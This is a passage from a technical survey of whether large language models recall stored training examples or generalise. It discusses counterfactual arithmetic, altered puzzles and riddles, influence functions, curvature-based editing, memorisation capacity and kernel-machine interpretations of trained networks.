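A model that succeeds on a changed task may still be relying on recall. There are only 3,136 sums of two-digit numbers in base 8, so a large model could store all of them, and its training text probably contains many. GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8 without being asked to work step by step, and it could have done so by using a stored table of sums. The same is possible in base 9, though GPT-4's low score there without examples makes it less likely. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can never be certain how rare a variant was in the training data, so the true gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions may be larger than they measured.

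A model can also pass an altered task by undoing the change. In their logic task, Wu and colleagues altered the premises to contradict common sense, for example by replacing "dogs" with "headphones". A model that had memorised the original problem could change the word back and recall the answer. GPT-4's score fell from 98.8 percent on the original problems to 82.7 percent on the altered ones, one of its smaller drops. The researchers think that changing the words back may explain the models' generally good results on the task. They could not find a way to forbid this, whereas in the task of drawing objects upside down they could tell the models not to use commands that rotate the whole picture.

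O'Brien and colleagues invent rules when the test begins, which makes it much less likely that a model has stored the answers. However, their test includes some rules that are already common, such as converting the result to base 8, and some rules leave particular numbers unchanged. For example, rotating the digits of 52 by two places gives 52. In the rotation task, the 72-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy stayed the same however many examples it received, because it was giving the ordinary answer, which was often right by chance.

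## Small changes to familiar problems

Adding in base 9 changes a rule of arithmetic. A tester can also keep the rules and change only the details of a well-known problem, such as its names, its numbers or one of its conditions. The model doesn't have to learn or apply anything unusual, but if it has stored the solution to the original, it may give that solution to the changed problem. Some researchers call this recitation.

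### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates in which a program could replace the names and numbers, subject to conditions such as that the answer must be a whole number. Fifty versions of each template gave 50 sets of 100 questions. The researchers tested 25 models, mostly small open ones, and put eight worked examples in each prompt. In a second version of the test, they also added a clause that has no bearing on the answer. These are some of the scores, in percent:

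| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference, but changing the numbers lowered the scores of many models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. But Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that Mirzadeh's paper used an unsuitable statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions.

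They also found it striking that a model's score varied between sets, which they would not expect of a pupil who understood the mathematics. Gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points between sets, but a solver with the same average accuracy on 100 independent questions would vary by about 4 points by chance alone, since $\sqrt{0.791 \times 0.209/100} \approx 0.041$. The variation is therefore what one would expect from a general method that sometimes makes mistakes.

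*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger swings, which chance can't explain. In the basic problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers kept the wording the same and tried four pairs of small numbers for N and M. A 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost never right with one pair and almost always right with another, in 60 attempts at each. Later reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on average, but their accuracy still fluctuated strongly.

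Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original one, M + 1. The models answered these questions reliably with all four pairs of numbers, so they could read the problem and do the sum. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise that the versions share the same structure. The fluctuations look more like the result of partial rules that depend on the particular numbers than of a single recited solution, which should fail on all four versions alike.

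### A clause that changes nothing

In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many problems in which similar remarks called for subtraction. They conclude that current models try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

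If so, the models went wrong because they responded to the new clause, and they were not repeating the steps of the original question. A model that had stored those steps and filled in the new numbers would have ignored the small kiwis and answered 190. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a solver might reasonably suppose that the five small kiwis do too.

In March 2026, researchers reran the test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 questions, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy at first dropped about as much as in 2024. The researchers then had GPT-5.5, which has a different developer than Claude, sort the clauses into irrelevant, ambiguous and relevant ones, and kept only the 117 questions with irrelevant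 clauses. On these, the models scored at most 2 points lower than without the clause, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

A clause about a discount for buying 50 or more of an item passed in a question about a smaller purchase. A remark that the goods had been on sale for €12 last month failed because the solver might use that price.

The rerun makes it likely that ambiguity caused much of the original drop, but it leaves some doubt about how much:

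- The filter removed 88 percent of the questions, and Claude Opus, acting as a second judge, would have kept 36 percent instead of 12. The two judges agreed only modestly, although the drop was close to zero with either selection.
- With 117 questions, each one counts for almost a point, so the test could miss a real drop of a few points.
- A language model that picks out the clearly irrelevant clauses may also be picking those that other language models find easy to ignore. In one of the 2024 problems, prices were 10 percent lower last year and the question was what Liam should pay now. A careful reader would use today's prices, but o1-preview applied the reduction. The rejected remark about last month's sale is similar, so the filter may have removed some fair questions along with the ambiguous ones.
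- The clauses were new, and nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original ones were ambiguous.

### Changing the condition that matters

Recitation is easier to recognise when the change makes the old solution wrong. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, a benchmark of 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of image problems, all in Chinese. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles from the internet and changed as few words as possible to make each one need a completely different solution. They were not allowed to change only the numbers, because the researchers considered models good at handling new numbers.

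In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. The answer is 300/130, or about 2.3 hours. In the changed version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. A model that recites the original solution still answers 2.3 hours. OpenAI's o1 failed on the changed problem even when it was translated into English.

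On the text problems, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.5 percent on the originals to 22.7 percent on the changed versions, and o1's fell from 86.1 to 29.9 percent. The average drop across all the models was 52 points. Models that wrote out long reasoning before answering did better on the originals but hardly better on the changed versions. On the image problems, many of which used famous optical illusions, GPT-4.5 fell from 91.2 to 17.9 percent.

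The models did especially badly on the 32 changed text problems that have no solution. Without help, o1 recognised 13.8 percent of them and DeepSeek-R1 only 3.1 percent. They seem to have treated every puzzle as if it had an answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) describes the same kind of failure in eleven models, which were almost perfect on 25 well-known logic puzzles but did worse than people on 149 altered versions.

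Newer models still show the effect, at least when they answer quickly. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without their extended reasoning modes. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and no trick is needed. The models solved 84.9 percent of 30 real riddles but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. When they failed on the altered ones, they had usually invented a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly recognised when no trick was needed. The 100 people in the study showed the opposite pattern, solving 50.5 percent of the riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered versions.

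The altered riddles are therefore not hard in themselves. But the human comparison is weak evidence about recitation, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle. Someone who has known the cowboy riddle since childhood might also answer "the horse" too quickly.

### Inability, misreading or a sensible guess

A model that gives the old answer may be unable to solve the changed problem, may have missed the change, or may have treated it as the user's mistake in copying a famous puzzle. Assuming a mistake would often be reasonable, since people rarely mean to ask questions such as when two cars driving apart will meet.

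To test whether models were unable to solve the changed problem, Malek and colleagues put it in a new setting. One of their puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the numbers by 1 and raises the third by 2, which changes all three remainders after division by 3 in the same way. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always differ, but if all 45 chameleons had the same colour, all three remainders would be 0.

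In the trivial version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. The version in a new setting has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and fans of two different teams who meet both switch to the third. The researchers made such versions for 64 of their 97 puzzles. These are the scores of some of the models, in percent:

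| Model | Famous puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this test did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points, so they could solve some trivial problems that they failed when the wording resembled a famous puzzle. In a separate check of o1's answers to all 97 trivial versions, 22 were wrong and followed the original puzzle's solution almost exactly. Still, o1 failed on 41 percent of the problems in the new setting, so resemblance to the original explains only part of its failures. The effect of resemblance may be larger than the 9-point difference, because the football problem has the same structure as the chameleon puzzle and could also trigger the old solution.

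The new setting doesn't show whether a model recited the old solution or suspected a mistake in the problem, because it removes the reason for both. To test for suspected mistakes, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and to follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on the changed problems from 29.9 to 41.0 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 22.7 to 26.3 percent. But the average gap between original and changed problems only shrank from 52 to 47 points, so suspected mistakes probably explain a small part of it. The instruction did affect the models, since Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 81.9 to 44.4 percent. Some models read the problems so literally that they refused to say whether a game was fair without a definition of fairness.

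Fascendini and colleagues measured how well each model had memorised a riddle by giving it the first 40 percent and asking it to continue word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely to solve the altered version. This links the errors to stored text, but a model might also make a sensible guess that the altered riddle was miscopied, which is only possible if it has learned the original. The researchers think this makes no difference, since either way the model relies on how the problem looks. But a model must detect the change to treat it as a copying error, whereas it could recite the stored answer without detecting it.

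A full control would therefore combine several tests on the same problems. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Why the model gives the old answer | Told to take the problem literally | Asked about the changed detail | Same logic in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot solve the changed problem | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| It overlooked the changed words | May improve | Wrong | Right |
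| It suspected a slip | Right | Right | Right |
| A stored solution overrides what it read | Mostly wrong | Right | Right |

The middle test would be to ask the model which way the cars are driving. Real models may combine several of these patterns, and some may miss a changed word because they predict the familiar one.

Recited solutions are more direct evidence of retrieval than failures in base 9, because the wrong answer comes from a known source. They show that a model can give a stored solution even when it is able to solve the problem as stated. But the researchers chose famous puzzles, which models are especially likely to have stored. A model that recites the chameleon proof may still work out the answer to a problem that was not in its training data.

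### Recalling or constructing a program

The same question arises when a model writes a program for a well-known algorithm, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, distinguish three ways a model can do this. It may recite a program almost word for word from its training data, retrieve the algorithm by rebuilding a program from what it knows about the algorithm, or synthesise a solution it has not seen in that form.

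Fifteen models were tested on 599 problems covering 77 textbook algorithms in seven programming languages, and on average their programs gave the right output 41.2 percent of the time. For the same algorithm, the success rate could drop by more than 10 points when the graph was given as a grid of numbers instead of a list of connections. A model with a flexible grasp of the algorithm should handle both formats, though reading a grid takes different code, in which a model can make new mistakes.

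Maveli and colleagues also compared the programs that different models wrote for the same problem. No two were identical, but about 80 percent of the pairs used the same underlying approach. The researchers take this as a sign of retrieval rather than recitation. However, they did not compare the programs with the training data, so two models could have recited different sources.

Their design does not separate retrieval from synthesis either, as they acknowledge. The algorithms they chose were almost certainly in the models' training data, so a model could have produced a correct program from memory or by working out the steps again. They write that telling these apart would require tracing which training examples influenced a particular program, or finding problems on which a recalled program and a newly constructed one would behave differently.

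## Tracing answers back to training documents and to weights

One way to find out whether a model retrieved an answer is to identify the training documents the answer depends on. The direct method is to delete a document, retrain the model from scratch and compare the answers. This takes far too much computation for a large language model, so researchers estimate the result without retraining.

### Influence functions

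An influence function estimates how the probability of an answer would change if one training document counted for slightly more during training:

$$\mathcal{I}(x) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^*)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x,\theta^*)$$

Here $x$ is the document, $\theta^*$ the trained weights, $\mathcal{L}$ the model's error in predicting the document, and $f$ the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight increases. The negative gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the error on the whole training set curves as the weights change, and multiplying the push by its inverse gives the resulting change in the weights. The gradient of $f$ then converts this into a change in the answer's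 log-probability. A positive score means that the document makes the answer more likely.

Suppose training sets a model's single weight to 4, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. If $\mathcal{L}$ is half the squared distance from the weight to a number, the gradient for 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and $H$ is 1, so extra emphasis on 10 raises the weight at a rate of 6 per unit of emphasis. Counting 10 twice adds one fifth of a unit, so the estimated rise is 1.2. The actual rise is 1, because the average of 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 10 is 5. This error shrinks as each item becomes a smaller part of the training data.

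In large models, the main uncertainty comes from the Hessian, which for 7 billion weights has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many to compute. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced it with an approximation that takes about 70 billion numbers for a model of this size. It treats the layers as independent of one another and covers only the MLP layers. They also compressed the gradients for the questions and ignored the effect of fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions.

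They checked the method by fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removing some of them and training again. Accuracy was 57 percent after they removed 2,000 examples at random and 38 percent after they removed the 2,000 most influential ones. It was 43 percent when they removed the examples ranked highest by a method that takes less computation because it compares gradients without the Hessian. The scores therefore identify examples that matter, but this check covered only a short round of fine-tuning because repeating it for the original training would have taken too much computation.

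### Documents with answers and documents with methods

Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They drew 5 million 512-token documents from the text both models were trained on. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. The smaller model's reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and problems about finding the slope of a line through two points. The larger model got the same slope questions and equations to solve, such as 5x + 21 = 91. The researchers scored every document for its effect on each complete answer, including the written steps, and adjusted the scores for how much information the answer contained.

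They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found answers to 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. The most influential document for the mountain question was a list of trivia that included almost the same question, with its answer. They found answers to the reasoning questions only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though they also counted answers whose steps were in separate documents.

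The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed a method instead. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that computes $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$ and an exam question about the same formula. Documents like these appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

Documents that mattered for one question also tended to matter for the same task with different numbers. A document's score for one slope question predicted its score for another well, whereas the scores for most pairs of factual questions were unrelated. This resembles the shared-cause test, applied to the training data instead of the network's parts. The questions' similar wording might have produced the correlation, so the researchers added control questions that need no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What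 is the slope of the line?" These mostly showed no correlation. But some of the correlation between the real questions seemed to come from the way the models laid out their steps.

For the same amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, and the total influence varied less between reasoning questions than between factual ones. In this sense, the models drew more evenly on their training data when they reasoned. But with the larger model, the top documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may have to appear many times in training for a model to memorise it, which would spread the influence on factual answers over more documents. They also allow that the difference may be noise, since the top document for the reasoning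 question with the most concentrated influence was irrelevant to that question.

### What the search left out

The sample contained about 2.5 billion tokens, only part of the models' training text. Scoring all the training text for one question would take about as much computing as the training itself. The models might therefore have used rare documents outside the sample that contained the exact answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to individual steps, and these usually did not rank highly. That argument is strongest for the two-step sums, where they found answers to steps in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 questions. For the slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps in total, so the absence of answers from the top documents is weak evidence. The formulas and the correlations are better evidence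 for those tasks.

A document that contains a step may be influential for another reason. The second most influential document for (5 − 3) × 12 contained 5 − 3, but it was a practice sheet on the order of operations. It ranked in the top ten for 11 of the 20 sums, so its influence probably came from the rules it demonstrated.

The search also left out the fine-tuning data and the attention weights. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attention weights matter. They trained tiny transformers on sequences generated by simple rules, such as repeating a string, then started other tasks from the resulting weights. On a test of recalling an item from a long input, starting with all the weights gave 18.8 percent accuracy, while starting with only the attention weights gave 99.0 percent.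 On addition with reversed digits, however, the MLP weights were more useful.

Even with a complete search, influence scores would not show what kind of procedure a model had learned. A page of worked sums could strengthen either a single method of adding or many partial rules like those in Llama 3. The study is still good evidence that these models did not answer by recalling worked solutions, at least for simple mathematics they could already do reliably.

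Influence functions start from the finished model. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues instead followed 128 passages through the training of the Pythia models. They counted a passage as memorised if a model could continue its first 32 tokens with exactly the next 32. At saved points in training, they simulated an update and calculated how much each training text in it changed the error on each passage. For memorised passages that occurred more than five times in the training data, updates from other texts tended to undo the learning, which may be why the model needed the repeats. For those that occurred five times or fewer, other updates had little effect on average. A rare document can therefore have a lasting effect on the model, so the gaps in the sample of Ruis and colleagues matter more for factual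 answers.

### Weights that many inputs use

Another way to separate storage from general skill is to look for weights that only a few training texts depend on. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring the curvature of the training loss.

A model's error can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights and the height is the error. Training moves downhill and ends near the bottom of a valley. From there, the ground rises steeply in some directions, where a small change to the weights increases the error a lot, and is almost flat in others. Curvature measures how sharply the ground bends upwards in a given direction.

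For a single memorised text, the loss curves sharply in some weight directions, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil the exact wording. But these directions differ from text to text, and the loss for the other texts is nearly flat along them. Averaged over many texts, the loss therefore curves less along the directions used for memorising than along those of a mechanism that many texts share. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for 999 others averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 2 for all 1,000 texts averages 2.

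Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, from about 20 million tokens of text. They split the weights of three late MLP layers into components, ranked these by curvature and removed the flattest, keeping those that made up 60 percent of the total curvature. The edit reduced the share of a set of memorised training passages that the model could continue word for word from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, the share fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

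The edit affected other abilities very unevenly:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained, in percent |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99 |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86 |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16 |

The edit reduced accuracy less on common facts than on rare ones. Accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent. In one maths problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original, finding 20, 80 and 160 sheep in three cities, but added them up to 220 instead of 260.

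Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate with specialised weights that little else uses. The second would fit the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found. Merullo and colleagues also allow that the flat directions may contain a precise and sophisticated method, such as the helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. If only one token in a thousand involved a sum, averaging would divide the curvature of even a perfect adding circuit, used for every sum, by a thousand. Flatness shows that the model rarely uses a component on ordinary text, but it doesn't distinguish a lookup table from a specialised algorithm. Measuring the curvature on text made up entirely of sums could help to tell them apart.

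The high scores for logical reasoning also need some caution, because a model whose reasoning has broken down still gets about half of true-or-false questions right, while a mistake in arithmetic almost always gives a wrong answer. The researchers give "False or not (True) and False" as an example of a problem that the edited model solved and the original did not. The edited model's answer, False, is right, but it combined the terms in the wrong order and misjudged one of them.

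Image classifiers allow a cleaner test of the method, because the researchers know what the network must have memorised. They trained one with random labels on 10 percent of its pictures. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6 percent of these pictures and the true label for 10.5 percent. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The network had already learned a general method that worked on most of the mislabelled pictures, but the memorised labels overrode it.

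### How much a weight can store

The retrieval claim also depends on how much a model has room to store. In 2025, John Morris and colleagues estimated this capacity in *How much can language models memorize?*. They separated what a model knows about its particular training data from what it knows about the process that produced the data. To measure the first kind alone, they used random data, which a model can only memorise. If there are $V$ possible tokens and the model gives the right one the probability $p_i$, the amount stored is

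$$M = \sum_i \left(\log_2 V + \log_2 p_i\right).$$

With 1,024 possible tokens, a blind guess leaves 10 bits of uncertainty. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half leaves 1 bit, so it has stored 9 bits about that token. As researchers add more random data, the total number of stored bits, $M$, eventually stops growing, and its maximum is the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues estimate this capacity at about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style transformers.

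*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) reports 2 bits per weight for facts such as the capital of a country. The two figures measure different things, because Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model can use flexibly.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can store about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes. OLMo 3, a recent open model family that includes one of this size, was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. That capacity works out to about 0.004 bits per token, far too little to store most of the text word for word. The million-entry addition table needs only about 11 million bits, less than 0.05 percent of the model's capacity.

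Models vary widely in how much of their training text they recite. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models from six families on passages from their own training data. Larger models within a family recited more, but rates differed up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, continued nearly 10 percent of the passages exactly. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same model size, which the researchers attribute to its larger training set.

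Morris and colleagues also trained language models on increasingly large amounts of text. The models memorised until their capacity was full. Beyond that point, they began to generalise and memorised particular texts less. The researchers call this change grokking, although the term usually means a delayed jump during a single training run.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether capacity also explains that delayed jump. They trained small transformers on half of all possible division problems modulo a prime number. When trained on random labels, their networks stored about 0.785 bits per weight. With a modulus of 113, the training answers amount to about 43,000 bits, so a network with roughly 55,000 weights should have just enough room to memorise them. If capacity determined the delay, networks above this size should memorise first and generalise later,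 but many of them generalised without delay.

Song and Ye explain this by comparing how fast a network memorises with how fast it generalises. The time a network needs to memorise random data depends mostly on how much of its capacity the data fills. By their formula, memorising takes about 3,100 passes through the data when the data fills half the capacity, but about 37 when it fills a tenth. A network with little spare capacity can therefore find the general method before it has finished memorising. Only networks above a certain size showed the delay in every run, and that size was roughly where memorising becomes faster than generalising. From these timings, they predicted that no network would show the delay consistently for primes above about 168. At 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed it in all ten runs.

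## What it could mean to say that models retrieve stored examples

People who say that language models retrieve what they have stored do not all mean the same thing, and evidence against one claim may have no bearing on another. There are at least four versions:

| Version | What the model stores | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stored strings | Pieces of training text | It outputs one of them |
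| Nearest examples | Training examples | It copies or averages the answers of the most similar ones, by a fixed measure of similarity |
| Learned similarity | Training examples, merged in the weights | It adds up contributions from all of them, weighted by a similarity that comes from training |
| Stored programs | Templates or small programs | It picks one that suits the prompt and fills in the details |

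### Stored strings

The stored-string version now appears mostly in metaphors. Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", and the writer Ted Chiang compared them to "a blurry JPEG of the web", referring to an image format that saves space by discarding detail. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* treats both as metaphors for approximate memorisation. On that reading, they imply something weaker than exact copying.

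Models do recite some passages word for word, but the claim that they only reproduce stored outputs fails as a general account. The claim also has to specify a minimum output length, because when outputs are short, even a network that computes its answers can fit it. In modular addition, for example, all 113 possible answers occurred as outputs in training, so such a network produces only tokens it has produced before. Nanda and colleagues' network got nearly all the held-out sums right, though it cannot have stored which answer goes with each of them. For longer outputs, induction heads continue random sequences that almost certainly never occurred in any training text.

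### Nearest examples

Subbarao Kambhampati's *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* calls language models "essentially n-gram models on steroids". Taken literally, this comes close to the nearest-example version. An n-gram model predicts the next token by counting what followed the same few tokens in its training text, so it has a fixed measure of similarity, by which two contexts are alike if their last few tokens match. Timothy Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* studies how closely rules built on such counts can approximate a transformer's predictions. These rules may approximate many of the predictions, but in modular addition the nearest examples are misleading.

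Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, encode a pair of numbers as a list of zeros with one 1 marking the first number and another marking the second. The distance between two pairs therefore depends only on how many numbers they share in the same position. For the held-out sum 100 + 50 modulo 113, the nearest stored pairs share one number with it, such as 100 + 51 and 99 + 50. There are 224 such pairs, and a training set with 30 percent of all pairs would contain about 67 of them. None has the correct answer, 37, because changing only one of the two numbers changes the sum.

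Averaging over more distant pairs does not help. Suppose a system has stored every sum except 100 + 50. Of the 12,544 pairs that share neither number with it, 112 have the answer 37, and each of the other 112 answers belongs to 111 pairs. Each wrong answer also belongs to two of the nearer pairs. If a nearer pair counts with weight $s$ and a distant one with weight $t$, the totals are

$$\text{right answer: } 112t, \qquad \text{each wrong answer: } 111t + 2s.$$

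As long as nearer pairs count for more than distant ones, the right answer gets the lowest total of all 113 candidates.

Another fixed measure could solve this problem by treating two pairs as similar when they have the same sum, but the person who chose that measure would have built the rule into it. The argument also applies only to tasks where the nearest examples have the wrong answer. Similar film reviews usually have the same label, so a model could label new ones well by copying the labels of the nearest stored reviews.

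### Learned similarity

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argued that training itself supplies the measure of similarity. A kernel machine is an older learning method that keeps its training examples and compares each new input with them. For a new input $x$ and training examples $x_i$, its output is

$$y = \sum_i a_i K(x, x_i) + b,$$

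where the kernel $K$ measures similarity, $a_i$ says how much example $i$ counts, and $b$ is a constant. Domingos showed that the output of a trained neural network can take the same form if the kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \int \nabla_w y(x) \cdot \nabla_w y(x')\, dt.$$

Here $\nabla_w y(x)$ is the gradient of the output for $x$. Two inputs are similar if the same weight changes would raise or lower both outputs together, and the integral adds up this similarity over training. The term $b$ is the output of the untrained network, and $a_i$ reflects how much a change in the output for example $i$ would have reduced its error, averaged over training.

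In the proof, each training step changes the weights by a sum of updates, one from each training example. An update changes the output for $x$ to the extent that it points in the same direction as the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. Adding up the effects of one example's updates over all of training gives that example's contribution to the final output for $x$.

A model with a single weight, $y = wx$, shows what the sum looks like. Suppose $w$ starts at 0 and the model trains on two examples, input 1 with target 2 and input 2 with target 4. Training raises $w$ to 2, with 0.4 coming from the first example and 1.6 from the second. For the new input 3, the examples contribute 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, so the output is 6. This is a weighted sum over training examples, as Domingos describes. Doubling the input gives the same output, and doubling is a procedure that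 works for any number.

The theorem assumes that the output and the error change smoothly with the weights, and that training takes infinitely small steps, each using all the training data. Real training takes larger steps on random batches. Domingos argued that a small change to the proof is enough to handle batches. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to finite steps and to common training methods such as Adam. Its formula describes the output averaged over the random choice of batches, with an error proportional to the step size. The formula does not cover neurons that replace negative values with zero, because their response is not smooth.

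Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data" and uses it for prediction. He also doubted that they discover new representations, arguing that gradient descent only selects from features fixed by the network's design. Guo and colleagues similarly describe prediction as "kernel-weighted retrieval and aggregation" of stored features.

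There are good reasons not to read the theorem as evidence of storage in the ordinary sense:

- In an ordinary kernel machine, the numbers $a_i$ and $b$ are the same for every question. In Domingos's formula they depend on $x$, as he acknowledged. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that, strictly, it is the rate at which the output changes at each moment of training that is a kernel machine.
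- Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that practical training steps depart from the smooth path enough to cause significant errors. They derived an exact version for classifiers, which requires the untrained network to give the same output for every input. This answers the complaints about accuracy and about coefficients that change with the question, but not the next two objections.
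- Evaluating the formula takes the training examples and the weights at every stage of training, and the finished network has neither. Domingos says that it holds the examples in superposition, merged in its weights. But the one-weight model above keeps only the number 2. Training it on a single example in which 5 should give 10 would have produced the same weight, so nobody could recover the examples from the finished model.
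- The theorem holds for any network that meets its conditions, whatever the network has learned. It applies equally to one that has memorised random labels and to one that adds correctly, so it can't help anyone tell them apart.

### A kernel machine that learns modular addition

Mallinar and colleagues found that kernel machines can also grok modular arithmetic, provided they learn their measure of similarity. In each round, their method, called a recursive feature machine, fits a kernel machine to the training sums, measures which input features most affect the output, and changes the kernel to emphasise those features. The next round uses the changed kernel.

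In the first round, the kernel treated all numbers as equally different, as in the nearest-example argument. With a modulus of 61, the machine answered every training sum correctly in every round, but its accuracy on held-out sums stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100 percent. While held-out accuracy was still flat, the matrix that defines the similarity was already changing steadily. It developed stripes, meaning that the link between a first number and a second came to depend only on their sum, or only on their difference, modulo 61.

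An ordinary kernel machine given a random matrix with stripes of this kind generalised without learning any features, and did better than the machines that learned them. So the stripes seem to be what makes the learned similarity work.

They also proved that a kernel machine can carry out the Fourier method, the trigonometric procedure that neural networks learn for this task. The proof covers subtraction, and the same argument works for addition. It uses a separate striped matrix for each candidate answer and assumes that the training data include all possible pairs. A full table would give the same answers for those pairs, but the kernel machine also matches the Fourier method on inputs that don't encode pairs of numbers, for which a table has no entry. The proof doesn't cover machines trained on only some of the pairs, but Mallinar and colleagues conjecture that these succeed for the same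 reason.

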